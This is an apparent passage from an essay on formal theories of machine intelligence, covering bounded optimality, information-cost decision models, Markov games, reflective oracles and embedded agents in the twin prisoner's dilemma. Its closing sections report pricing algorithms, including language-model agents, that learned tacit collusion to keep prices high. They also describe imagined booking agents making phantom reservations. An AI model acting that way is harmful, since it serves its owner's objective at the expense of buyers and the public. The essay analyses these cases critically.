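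They caution against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, so it should be compared with a training procedure or given the same training data as the model. Even then, a specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark.

Their list of shortcomings includes many of those above, and it carries some extra weight because Legg and Hutter co-wrote the report. AIXI can't represent itself or another AIXI as part of its environment, since it is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. They repeat the standard reply that switching reference machines adds only a constant, but concede that in practice the choice may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". As a remedy, they suggest training a predictor on as much interesting data as possible, which leaves people to decide what is interesting.

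They also raise the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this world, since almost all of those worlds are nothing like ours. One could restrict the average to tasks of present and future human interest, but a hard restriction would void many of AIXI's guarantees and bring back the problem of listing the tasks that matter, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

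The remaining problem is the computing power required. Algorithms exist that approach AIXI as they get more time, so in principle a longer run can produce a higher score. With brute-force versions, however, even steady improvement takes very rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Legg and Hutter deliberately left this requirement out of their 2007 definition because they thought a machine's intelligence doesn't depend on how much computation it uses.

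## Intelligence as the best a limited machine can do

Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a theory of good decisions can lead to odd behaviour if it ignores the effort of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so complying fully with expected utility theory would mean computing it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would end in paradox.

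Several researchers hold that a definition of intelligence should require only what a finite machine can do, which rules out AIXI as the standard because no computer can run it.

### From good enough to the best possible

The economist Herbert Simon began this work in the 1950s. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. Simon later called this bounded rationality. He treated limits on computation as fixed conditions of the decision problem, like the limit that an animal's top speed puts on its actions.

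Simon's choosers satisfice, meaning they stop searching once they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, taking the first acceptable offer is a sensible rule. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Sixteen further moves can be played in about $10^{24}$ legal ways, but he examined fewer than 100 lines by looking only for clearly won positions.

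Simon conceded that the shortcuts people use may not be the best ones, even for a chooser with the same capacity. AI researchers needed another concept to define the best ones. In 1987 Eric Horvitz, from Stanford's medical AI programme, used the term "bounded optimality" for making the best use of computation, given the problems an agent expects and its limited reasoning resources. He also worked on flexible algorithms, which return better answers the longer they run.

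### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguished bounded optimality from three other standards in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). To illustrate all four, suppose the delivery robot has reached a junction, and each second of thought lowers its utility by 1 because parcels are waiting. It could use any of three procedures.

| Procedure | Value of the action it picks | Thinking time | Net value |
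|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 10 | 8 seconds | 2 |
| Heuristic | 7 | 1 second | 6 |
| Reflex | 4 | none | 4 |

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. In this example, it would collect 10 immediately, but none of the robot's procedures can do that.

An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking. The exact planner meets this standard but has the lowest net value of the three. Russell and Subramanian point out that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

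An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. The statistician I. J. Good described this in 1971 as maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. If the robot could compare its procedures instantly, it would pick the heuristic and net 6. But if it spends three seconds working out that the heuristic is best, it nets only 3, and it would have done better to act on reflex.

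Bounded optimality applies to the robot's program instead of its individual decisions. The designer looks for the program that will do best on the robot's hardware. In the example, that program runs the heuristic immediately, without first considering the alternatives.

### The best program for a given machine

Formally, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{opt}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

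Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a class of environments with a probability for each. $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility when $M$ runs program $l$ in an environment from that class. The formula for a perfectly rational agent is almost the same, but it maximises over every function from observations to actions, including functions that no program could compute in time.

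The value depends on both what the machine does and when it does it. A chess program that searched to the end of the game before every move would find excellent moves but lose on time.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says he wanted a definition that was guaranteed to have a solution. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must do best. He concludes that rational action makes no sense as a notion for a bounded system, and that we can only ask which configuration does best on average. This suggests an answer to Savage's puzzle. A good betting program might guess the digit of π when the prize is small and compute it when the prize is large, and the designer can judge the program by its average winnings after costs.

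Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best for simple machines that choose from a list of procedures. If each second of running time lowers the value of an answer by a fixed amount $c$, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q-ct$, where $q$ is the quality of its answer and $t$ is its running time. The robot should therefore use the planner when $c$ is below about 0.43, the heuristic when $c$ is between 0.43 and 3, and the reflex when $c$ is above 3. If the only time pressure is a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes before it.

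The answer changes if the deadline is unknown. Suppose the robot must act when a signal arrives, and the signal is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The robot can run the reflex, then the heuristic, then the planner, and act on the best result it has when the signal comes. It will have only the reflex's result with probability 0.1, the heuristic's with probability 0.8 and the planner's with probability 0.1. The expected value is 7.0, compared with 6.3 for running the heuristic alone and 2 for running the planner alone.

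Russell and Subramanian tested this kind of program in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower networks were more accurate. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network. The size of the gain depends on the accuracy curve they assumed, but the simulation shows that a better program can raise performance on the same hardware.

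### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A slightly faster chip could change which program is exactly optimal, so Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. In such comparisons, a sorting method whose running time grows as $n\log n$ is a real advance on one that grows as $n^2$, but making each step twice as fast is not.

A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every complexity $n>n_0$,

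$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

$V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program needs only a constant-factor speed-up to match any other program in sufficiently complex environments. Results about ordinary algorithms apply here, because a classically optimal algorithm is also asymptotically bounded optimal for the corresponding task.

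The looser standard also lets a designer build a good program without knowing how much time it will have. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and has the agent run them in order. If the real deadline is $t$, one of the designer's deadlines, $B$, is at least $t$ and less than $2t$. The agent finishes the program for $B$ after at most $1+2+4+\dots+B$ seconds, which is less than $2B$ and therefore less than $4t$. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes before $t$ with an answer at least as good as the best program for $t could give. If no signal stops the agent, an optimal design also needs a target quality, which is Simon's aspiration level.

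Engineers can also combine such programs into larger systems, as long as they can work out how to divide the time among the parts. The weakness of the standard is that $k$ can be any constant, so a program that needed a machine a billion times faster would formally qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would not be happy with an enormous $k$.

### Measuring the cost of thought in information

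Russell and Subramanian count the cost of thinking in time. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, count it in information. Their agent starts with a habit, the probability $p_0(x)$ of choosing each option $x$ before it thinks. Thinking changes these probabilities to $p(x)$, and bigger changes cost more. The agent's choice probabilities are the ones that maximise

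$$\sum_x U(x)\,p(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its habit, and it is zero if the agent hasn't moved at all. The parameter $\beta$ sets the exchange rate, so thought is cheap when $\beta$ is large. This is known as the free-energy approach because physicists use an expression of the same form. The solution is

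$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=0$ the agent simply follows its habit, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes perfectly rational.

For a single trip, the delivery robot's short route was worth 5 and its long route 4. If the robot habitually takes each route half the time and $\beta=1$, it should take the short route 73% of the time.

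| Behaviour | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route half the time | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Short route 73% of the time | 4.73 | 0.11 | 4.62 |
| Always the short route | 5.00 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

An agent can produce these probabilities without comparing every option. It draws an option at random according to its habit, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available, and otherwise draws again. The robot would always accept the short route and would accept the long one 37% of the time, averaging about 1.5 draws. The number of draws depends on the share of options that are good, so choosing among a million options need not take longer than choosing among a hundred.

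In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) derive the logarithm from the requirement that information costs add up across stages. Narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those, should have twice the cost of doing it once, and only a logarithm has this property. If one option in ten is acceptable, an agent drawing at random needs ten draws on average. Finding a one-in-a-million option therefore takes a thousand times as many draws as finding a one-in-a-thousand option, but its information cost is only twice as high. They concede that the exact relationship between information cost and computing time or memory is unknown.

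Proponents of the free-energy account also claim that it avoids a regress that affects metalevel rationality. An agent that weighs the resources used by thinking must then weigh the resources used by that weighing, and so on. In this account, the agent doesn't know its own limits. It searches until something interrupts it, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats this as a fundamental difference from Russell's work on metareasoning.

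An example from Ortega and Braun suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. Someone draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. If each draw reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best policy is to stop after about 35 draws. Somebody has to work out that number. The agent can avoid the regress if a designer or evolution has already done so, but bounded optimality avoids it the same way.

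The approach has a physical basis in Landauer's principle, which links a unit of information to a minimum amount of energy. Genewein and colleagues cite 2025 work by Perrier that uses this principle to derive lower bounds on the energy intelligent computation requires. These bounds apply to any machine but don't identify the best program for a particular one.

### Human errors as a sensible use of effort

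If people are limited machines, some of their mistakes may come from good programs. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call the study of this possibility resource-rational analysis. A researcher states the problem that a mental process solves, lists the procedures a brain might use and the effort each requires, and works out which best balances accuracy and effort. The researcher then compares that procedure's predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

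One example is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen. Suppose someone starts 16 units from the right answer and each adjustment halves the error. The penalty is 1 for each unit of error and 3 for each adjustment. The first adjustment removes 8 units of error and the second removes 4, but a third would remove only 2. The best policy is therefore to stop after two, with the estimate still 4 units off in the direction of the anchor. If the penalty for an adjustment were 5, it would be best to stop after one, 8 units off. The analysis predicts that the bias will grow when the penalty for taking time is higher, which an experimenter can check.

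Without such a check, researchers could use the method to excuse almost any behaviour. Russell, who is sympathetic to the method, says one can show that human mistakes are the product of a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions". Ortega and colleagues point out that one can construct an objective that any given behaviour maximises. Resource-rational explanations are therefore convincing only when researchers have independent evidence of the resources a decision requires, or when the explanations predict how behaviour will change. Russell also thinks that much of what people do is an accident of evolution, so he does not want AI researchers to try to copy it.

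### Whether anyone can find the best program

Even when a best program for a task exists, people may be unable to find it, and the search can be much harder than the task itself. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. It can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they don't claim to know which is best at chess. Even arranging a fixed list of procedures can be hard. John Binder showed that, for arbitrary deadline distributions, any algorithm that looks up the probabilities one at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

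This matters less if the designer does the search once and the agent uses the result many times. The robot nets 2 more per decision with the heuristic than with the reflex, so 500 decisions would offset a loss of 1,000 from the search. The designer can also settle for an approximation. Russell and Subramanian prove that if learned procedures are within $\epsilon$ of the best ones, and the estimates of their quality are accurate to within $\epsilon_q$, the resulting program very probably falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. The proof assumes that learning happens outside the agent, and they leave open the case where the agent itself learns.

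Progress in AI suggests that real programs have been far from optimal. The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Genewein and colleagues report applies, for example, to matching AlexNet, a state-of-the-art image classifier in 2012. Over ten years, that rate would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold, so the machines of 2012 could have run much better training programs than anyone had written. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even with more computing power, and that breakthroughs have come from making search more efficient, for example with heuristics and better starting assumptions. This supports Russell and Subramanian's emphasis on the program, but it also shows that their definition gives little help in recognising an optimal one.

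A supporter of AIXI might reply that if a standard can be useful when nobody knows how to meet it, AIXI can be a useful standard too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative standards from practical advice, using the example of Peano's axioms, which are the standard for correct arithmetic but not advice on how to teach it. Similarly, AIXI could be the standard for intelligence, and bounded optimality could be advice for engineers. Some philosophers reject this kind of division. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes epistemologists who argue that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human belief because nobody can check all of their beliefs for consistency.

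AIXI can serve as an upper limit either way, but comparing two real programs with it is a poor way to tell which is better. For example, the robot's exact planner always picks the action an ideal agent would have picked at the start, but it is still the worst of the three procedures to install.

### The choice of machine and environments

The best program also depends on the machine. On a chip twice as fast, the robot's heuristic would still do better than its planner, netting 6.5 to the planner's 6. If the chip were three times as fast, the planner would do better, with about 7.3 to the heuristic's 6.7. This dependence is less troubling than the Legg–Hutter score's dependence on a reference machine, because $M$ is a physical device that anyone can inspect. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs will stay much the same across a wide range of machines that are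 neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions.

A more serious problem is that a very simple machine can be bounded optimal by default. If a thermostat's circuit can run only one program, it is running the best program it can, yet few people would call it intelligent. Bounded optimality measures how well a designer has used a machine, not how capable the machine is. To compare a thermostat with a robot, we have to compare the value $V$ that each achieves in the same class of environments.

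Russell and Subramanian leave the designer to choose the class of environments, along with the probabilities and the utility function. If the designer chooses only letters to be sorted, the best program may be able to do nothing except sort mail. A designer who wanted generality could choose all computable environments with Legg and Hutter's weights. The bounded-optimal program would then be the one with the highest Legg–Hutter score that the machine could achieve. This would combine the two definitions, but the weights would still depend on an arbitrary reference machine.

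## Good decisions among other decision-makers

The Legg–Hutter score and bounded optimality both rank policies by the reward they earn in a given class of environments. This works if the environment responds by a fixed rule. When the environment contains other agents that choose their own policies, a policy's reward depends on their choices, which may depend on what they expect the first agent to do.

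### Markov games and equilibrium

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Like an MDP, it has states and transition probabilities, but all the agents act at once. The next state depends on their actions together, and each agent $i$ has its own reward $R_i$. If the agents follow the policies $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, the value of state $s$ to agent $i$ is

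$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

where $a_t$ lists everyone's actions at step $t$. An MDP is the special case with one agent. In an MDP some policy has the highest value, but in a Markov game an agent generally can't rank its own policies without knowing the others'.

Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write $\pi^*$ for such a set and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for everyone's policies in it except agent $i$'s. The condition is then

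$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s)=\max_{\pi_i}V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s)$$

for every agent $i$, where the maximum runs over all the policies $\pi_i$ that the agent could use. Every finite Markov game with discounted rewards has at least one equilibrium that meets this condition from every state. Many games have several.

Suppose two delivery robots approach each other in a corridor, and each must keep to its own left or right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they block each other. If both keep left, they pass on smoother floor than if both keep right. The first number in each cell is the row robot's reward, and the second is the column robot's.

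| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Keep right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has three equilibria. In the first, both robots keep left and get 4 each. In the second, both keep right and get 2 each. In either case, a robot that switched sides alone would get 0. In the third, each robot picks a side at random, keeping right two thirds of the time, and gets 1.33 on average.

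Whether keeping left is the best decision depends on what the other robots do. A robot that joins a building where all the others keep right will get nothing by keeping left. If the other robot keeps right with probability $q$, left is worth $4(1-q)$ and right is worth $2q$, so right is better once $q$ is above two thirds. Expected utility theory gives an answer for any $q$, but the description of the game doesn't determine $q$, and the other robot has the same problem. If the robots also disagreed about which side was smoother, they wouldn't both prefer the same equilibrium.

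New arrivals can change which equilibrium a group ends up in. Suppose 100 robots in a building all keep left, and a firm brings in 250 more that learned to keep right in training. Each of the original robots now meets a right-keeper about 72% of the time, so it does better by switching to the right. Every robot then gets a payoff of 2 per meeting, whereas the original robots used to get 4, even though keeping right was the best policy in the setting where the newcomers were trained.

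### Teams with one goal and separate views

Decisions involving several agents can be difficult even without conflicting interests or rival conventions. If one firm owns all the robots and gives them a single shared reward, a best set of policies exists, but finding it can be extremely hard.

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models decision-making by a team of agents. It has states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities that depend on everyone's actions, and one reward that the team shares. After each step, every agent receives a private observation with partial information about the state, and it must act on its own observations alone. The model assumes that all agents follow their assigned policies, so it does not cover agents that are faulty or lie.

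Suppose each of two robots sees one of two signals before each decision and then takes one of two actions. A robot with three decisions to make must choose an action for each of 14 possible sequences of signals, so it has $2^{14}$, or 16,384, policies. The pair has about 268 million combinations of policies. With five decisions each, the pair has about $2\times10^{37}$.

A clever algorithm can skip most of these combinations, but the problem is still hard in the worst case. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein studied the problem of deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward within a number of steps no larger than the number of states. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer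 can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Therefore no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and this conclusion doesn't rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

By contrast, an algorithm can solve an MDP in polynomial time. A single agent with a partial view faces a harder problem, but it can summarize its history as a probability for each state. An agent in a team must also consider what its teammates have seen, because that determines what they will do. If the robots could share every observation instantly and without using resources, the team would face the single agent's problem. The result also concerns the worst case, so many real teams may be easier to plan for. Still, the best policy a designer can find for a team may be far worse than the best one that exists.

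### The grain-of-truth problem

Agents with different interests can try to learn what the others will do. Suppose the same agents play a game over and over, and each acts as well as it can given its beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each agent also gave the others' actual policies positive prior probability. Game theorists call this condition on the prior a grain of truth.

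The condition is hard to meet because the other agents' policies depend on their beliefs. Suppose each corridor robot believes that the other either always keeps left or always keeps right. The best policy under that belief is to guess on the first meeting and then copy the side the other used. If one robot starts on the left and the other on the right, both switch sides for the second meeting and block each other again. Each has now seen the other use both sides, which had probability zero under its belief, so Bayes' rule cannot give an updated belief.

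Adding "guess, then copy" to each robot's list of hypotheses isn't enough. If the other robot might be a copier, it can be better to keep the same choice for a while and see whether the other robot copies it, and that policy isn't on either list. Adding it changes the best response again. The robots need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses of agents who reason with that same set.

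AIXI has an extreme form of this problem. It can't represent another AIXI, so when two AIXIs interact, each assigns zero probability to the other's policy, and Kalai and Lehrer's result doesn't apply to them.

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way round this in 2015 with reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers no computer could work out. An ordinary oracle answers questions about ordinary programs. Questions about programs that consult the oracle require a stronger one, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?" about programs that consult that same oracle.

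A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, which seems to create a paradox. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly the threshold $p$ in the query. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

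AIXI-like agents that use a reflective oracle can include one another among their hypotheses, which solves the grain-of-truth problem for ideal agents. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that converge on the right answers. But the program generally can't determine when its guesses have become accurate, so this is far from a method for building agents.

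### Agents that predict their own actions

An AIXI with a reflective oracle can predict its rivals, but it still treats its own policy as outside the world. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, drop this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025. They study embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about and can be predicted by other agents in it. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards.

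Let $h$ be the agent's history, $a$ its next action and $e$ what it then observes, including any reward. If $w(\lambda\mid h)$ is the current probability of universe $\lambda$, the agent predicts

$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}.$$

AIXI revises its beliefs only when it observes something. The right-hand equation adds the new idea that an embedded agent also revises its beliefs when it acts, giving more weight to universes in which it was likely to act that way. If some of those universes contain copies of the agent, its own choice is evidence about what the copies will choose.

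The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to these predictions. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. In causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, only the action's effects count. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The first reason won't persuade someone who thinks cooperating in these cases is a mistake.

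### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the best-known case of this kind, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

On the standard account, the other player cooperates with some probability $q$ that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Cooperating is worth $3q$, and defecting is worth $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$. Defecting is better by $1+q$, whatever $q$ is. Both players therefore defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and get 1 each.

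An embedded agent uses two probabilities that the other player will cooperate, one for each action the agent might take. If it is certain that the other player is a copy, it expects both of them to make the same move. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so it cooperates. If the other player is an imperfect copy that matches either move with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $s+5(1-s)=5-4s$. Cooperating is better when $s$ is above $5/7$, or about 71%.

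Causal decision theorists reply that the copy's move is already settled, or at least beyond the agent's control, so defecting gains at least 1 whatever the copy does. Defenders of evidential reasoning point out that two agents who reason causally get 1 each, while two who reason evidentially get 3 each. Causal theorists can accept those figures and still deny that they make cooperation rational, because neither agent's choice alone causes the better outcome. The mathematics of the embedded account makes the evidential reasoning exact but doesn't settle this dispute.

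Two identical robots that don't know they are copies could find out by playing repeatedly. Suppose each cares only about the current round and initially assigns a 10% probability to the other being a copy. Each also assumes that a stranger would choose its moves in the first few rounds by coin flip.

| Round | Belief that the other is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
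| 1 | 10% | 1.65 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.77 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 31% | 1.96 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 47% | 2.21 | 2.06 |

Because the robots are identical, they both defect in the first three rounds. A copy was certain to match those moves and a stranger had only a one-in-eight chance of matching them, so each robot becomes more confident that its opponent is a copy. In the fourth round both cooperate, and this match increases their confidence further. After a single mismatch, each robot would have ruled out a copy and gone back to defecting.

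The result depends on the prior. If one stranger in five always defects, the robots can't use a long run of mutual defection to distinguish a copy from that kind of stranger. With these payoffs, they then defect forever unless their prior probability of facing a copy is more than about 9%. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for slightly different payoffs, for which the threshold would be about 17%.

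They argue that Occam's razor favours a high prior, because a universe with two copies of one program has a much shorter description than one with two different programs. They also prove that Solomonoff's prior links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, whichever reference machine one uses. But the theorem doesn't establish that the link between two particular agents is strong enough to pass a threshold like 9%. That can still depend on the reference machine, as can much else in this theory.

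### What the proofs assume

The main convergence theorem concerns a game that repeats forever, in which every agent sees the others' past actions and knows its own rewards. Each agent must start with a grain of truth about the whole universe, including itself. It must also give every possible history a positive probability, so that it has a defined belief about what would follow any action. Under these conditions, play comes close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts as well as possible by its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

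That is much weaker than acting well given the actual facts. An agent that is sure to cooperate never sees what would have happened if it had defected. It may believe that its partner would have defected too, which makes cooperating the best choice, or that its partner would have cooperated anyway, which makes defecting worth 5. It can't learn from observation which belief is right. To prove convergence to an equilibrium in which all the agents assess such alternatives in the same way, Meulemans and colleagues have to assume that the agents share exactly the same prior.

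When agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, the theory rules out even less. Any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents hold suitable dogmatic beliefs, like those that can trap AIXI.

In that wider setting, even an agent that leaves itself out of its model can learn to cooperate with its twin if one of its hypotheses is that the world copies its moves. That hypothesis is false, because the agent's move doesn't cause the twin's. The embedded agent also cooperates, but without the false belief.

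Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions in which agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. One uses a reflective oracle and the other uses a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, and neither device is computable. The inductor's hypotheses include programs that consult the inductor itself. It is closer to Solomonoff's original method than the oracle is, but agents that use it must share a prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

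The framework also adds equilibria but does not determine which one occurs. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium if the agents regard their choices as independent, so mutual defection remains possible alongside mutual cooperation. To find the best decision, an agent still has to know which equilibrium it is in.

### The argument that unilateral optimisation undermines itself

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream AI development largely ignores these problems. Developers train models on fixed collections of text, tune them against a frozen reward model and grade them on benchmarks that don't respond to what the model does. The paper uses "solipsistic" to describe this approach, which treats the world as independent of the agent's policy and other agents as patterns to predict. In an imagined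 example, rival booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Each system meets its objective, but tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

The June 2026 argument rests on three definitions. A problem has endogenous non-stationarity if deploying a policy changes the transition probabilities or rewards because others adapt to it. The train-test-deploy gap is $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$, the policy's expected reward on historical data minus its expected reward once others have responded. Optimisation is self-undermining if

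$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}}<0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable settings. In words, the small change that most improves performance in training makes it worse in deployment.

Suppose two courier firms each charge 10 for a delivery that costs them 4, and each has 50 customers. In the historical data, a firm gains 15 customers for each unit by which it undercuts its rival, and the rival never responds. Based on these data, a firm whose pricing program cuts its price by $x$ would earn a profit of $(6-x)(50+15x)$, so a cut of 1 would raise profit from 300 to 325. But if the rival matches every cut, no customers move and profit is $50(6-x)$, so a cut of 1 lowers it to 250.

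Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimisation is self-defeating whenever others' responses harm the agent by more than it directly gains. In the courier example, this happens if the rival matches more than about 44% of each cut. The proof therefore doesn't show that optimising alone must fail wherever others adapt. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that more capable systems will provoke stronger reactions, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof.

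Their evidence from pricing algorithms supports a somewhat different conclusion. They cite Calvano and colleagues, who found in 2020 that simple learning programs in simulated markets learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. The programs kept prices high by answering a price cut with a temporary price war. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2025 that similar programs can learn collusive policies by playing against themselves, and others have reported above-competitive prices among agents built on language models.

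Collusion by these programs raised their owners' profits at the buyers' expense, so the programs didn't undermine themselves. The evidence better supports another of the paper's concepts, equilibrium selection risk, which is the welfare lost when a new system moves a group from one equilibrium to a worse one. The right-keeping robots in the corridor caused such a shift, which reduced each pair's combined reward from 8 to 4.

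The courier example also suggests that attention to others' responses isn't enough to produce good outcomes. A program that ignores its rival cuts its price, which helps customers, while one that predicts the rival will match the cut keeps the price at 10. Two pricing programs built on the same model might reason like the twins and "cooperate" by fixing prices. Trivedi and colleagues would not call this cooperation, since they use the word for the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Rules can help with that selection. For example, work by Banchio and Skrzypacz, which Trivedi and colleagues cite, found that automated bidders collude more readily in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid.

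Trivedi and colleagues also consider the reply that a better predictor could foresee how everyone will respond. They answer that a large deployment creates unprecedented situations, that people react to predictions about them, and that modelling everyone's model of everyone else has to stop somewhere. The reflective constructions address the last point in theory, since their predictor is already consistent with the agents that use it, but they require uncomputable devices. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy if it imposed outcomes that the people affected could not contest.

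### Whether the Legg–Hutter score already covers cooperation

Trivedi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper as an example of solipsistic assumptions. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues reply that Legg and Hutter's score covers all computable environments, including changing ones and "all computable cooperative tasks". They conclude that maximising the score doesn't, in principle, lead to solipsistic superintelligence. The two groups overlap, since Joel Leibo is an author of both papers.

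The reply is right about stationarity, because an environment in the Legg–Hutter score can respond to everything the agent has done so far. A rival that matches price cuts can be written as a short program, and so can one that learns from the agent's behaviour and changes its own. A policy that kept cutting prices regardless of the rival's response would lose reward in those environments, which would lower its score.

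The definition works less well for the twin prisoner's dilemma. In each environment, the other player is a particular program. If that program must move without seeing the agent's choice, it cooperates with some probability $q$, and the agent gains $1+q$ by defecting. So in a single round, defecting earns the higher score in every such environment, however the environments are weighted. But two copies of an agent that defects get 1 each, while two copies of an agent that cooperates with its twin get 3 each. The score doesn't reflect this advantage because every agent is tested in the same list of environments. An environment containing a copy of agent A pairs A with its twin, but pairs agent B with A. The score therefore accounts for how an environment responds to an agent's actions, but not for how the environment depends on which agent is acting. This matters if developers run many copies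 of one system at once.

Considering only computable environments also excludes those that contain other AIXIs. Genewein and colleagues point to the embedded framework as a recent answer to this gap. Complex environments also get less weight in the score, and one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much. Environments full of adaptive people are presumably complex, so a system could do badly in them and still have a high score, though not the highest.

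Even the highest possible score wouldn't guarantee cooperation in Trivedi and colleagues' sense. The score measures the agent's own reward, so in an environment that rewards profit, a policy that colludes to keep prices high can score better than one that competes. An agent must take others into account to score well, but it may use what it knows about them at their expense.

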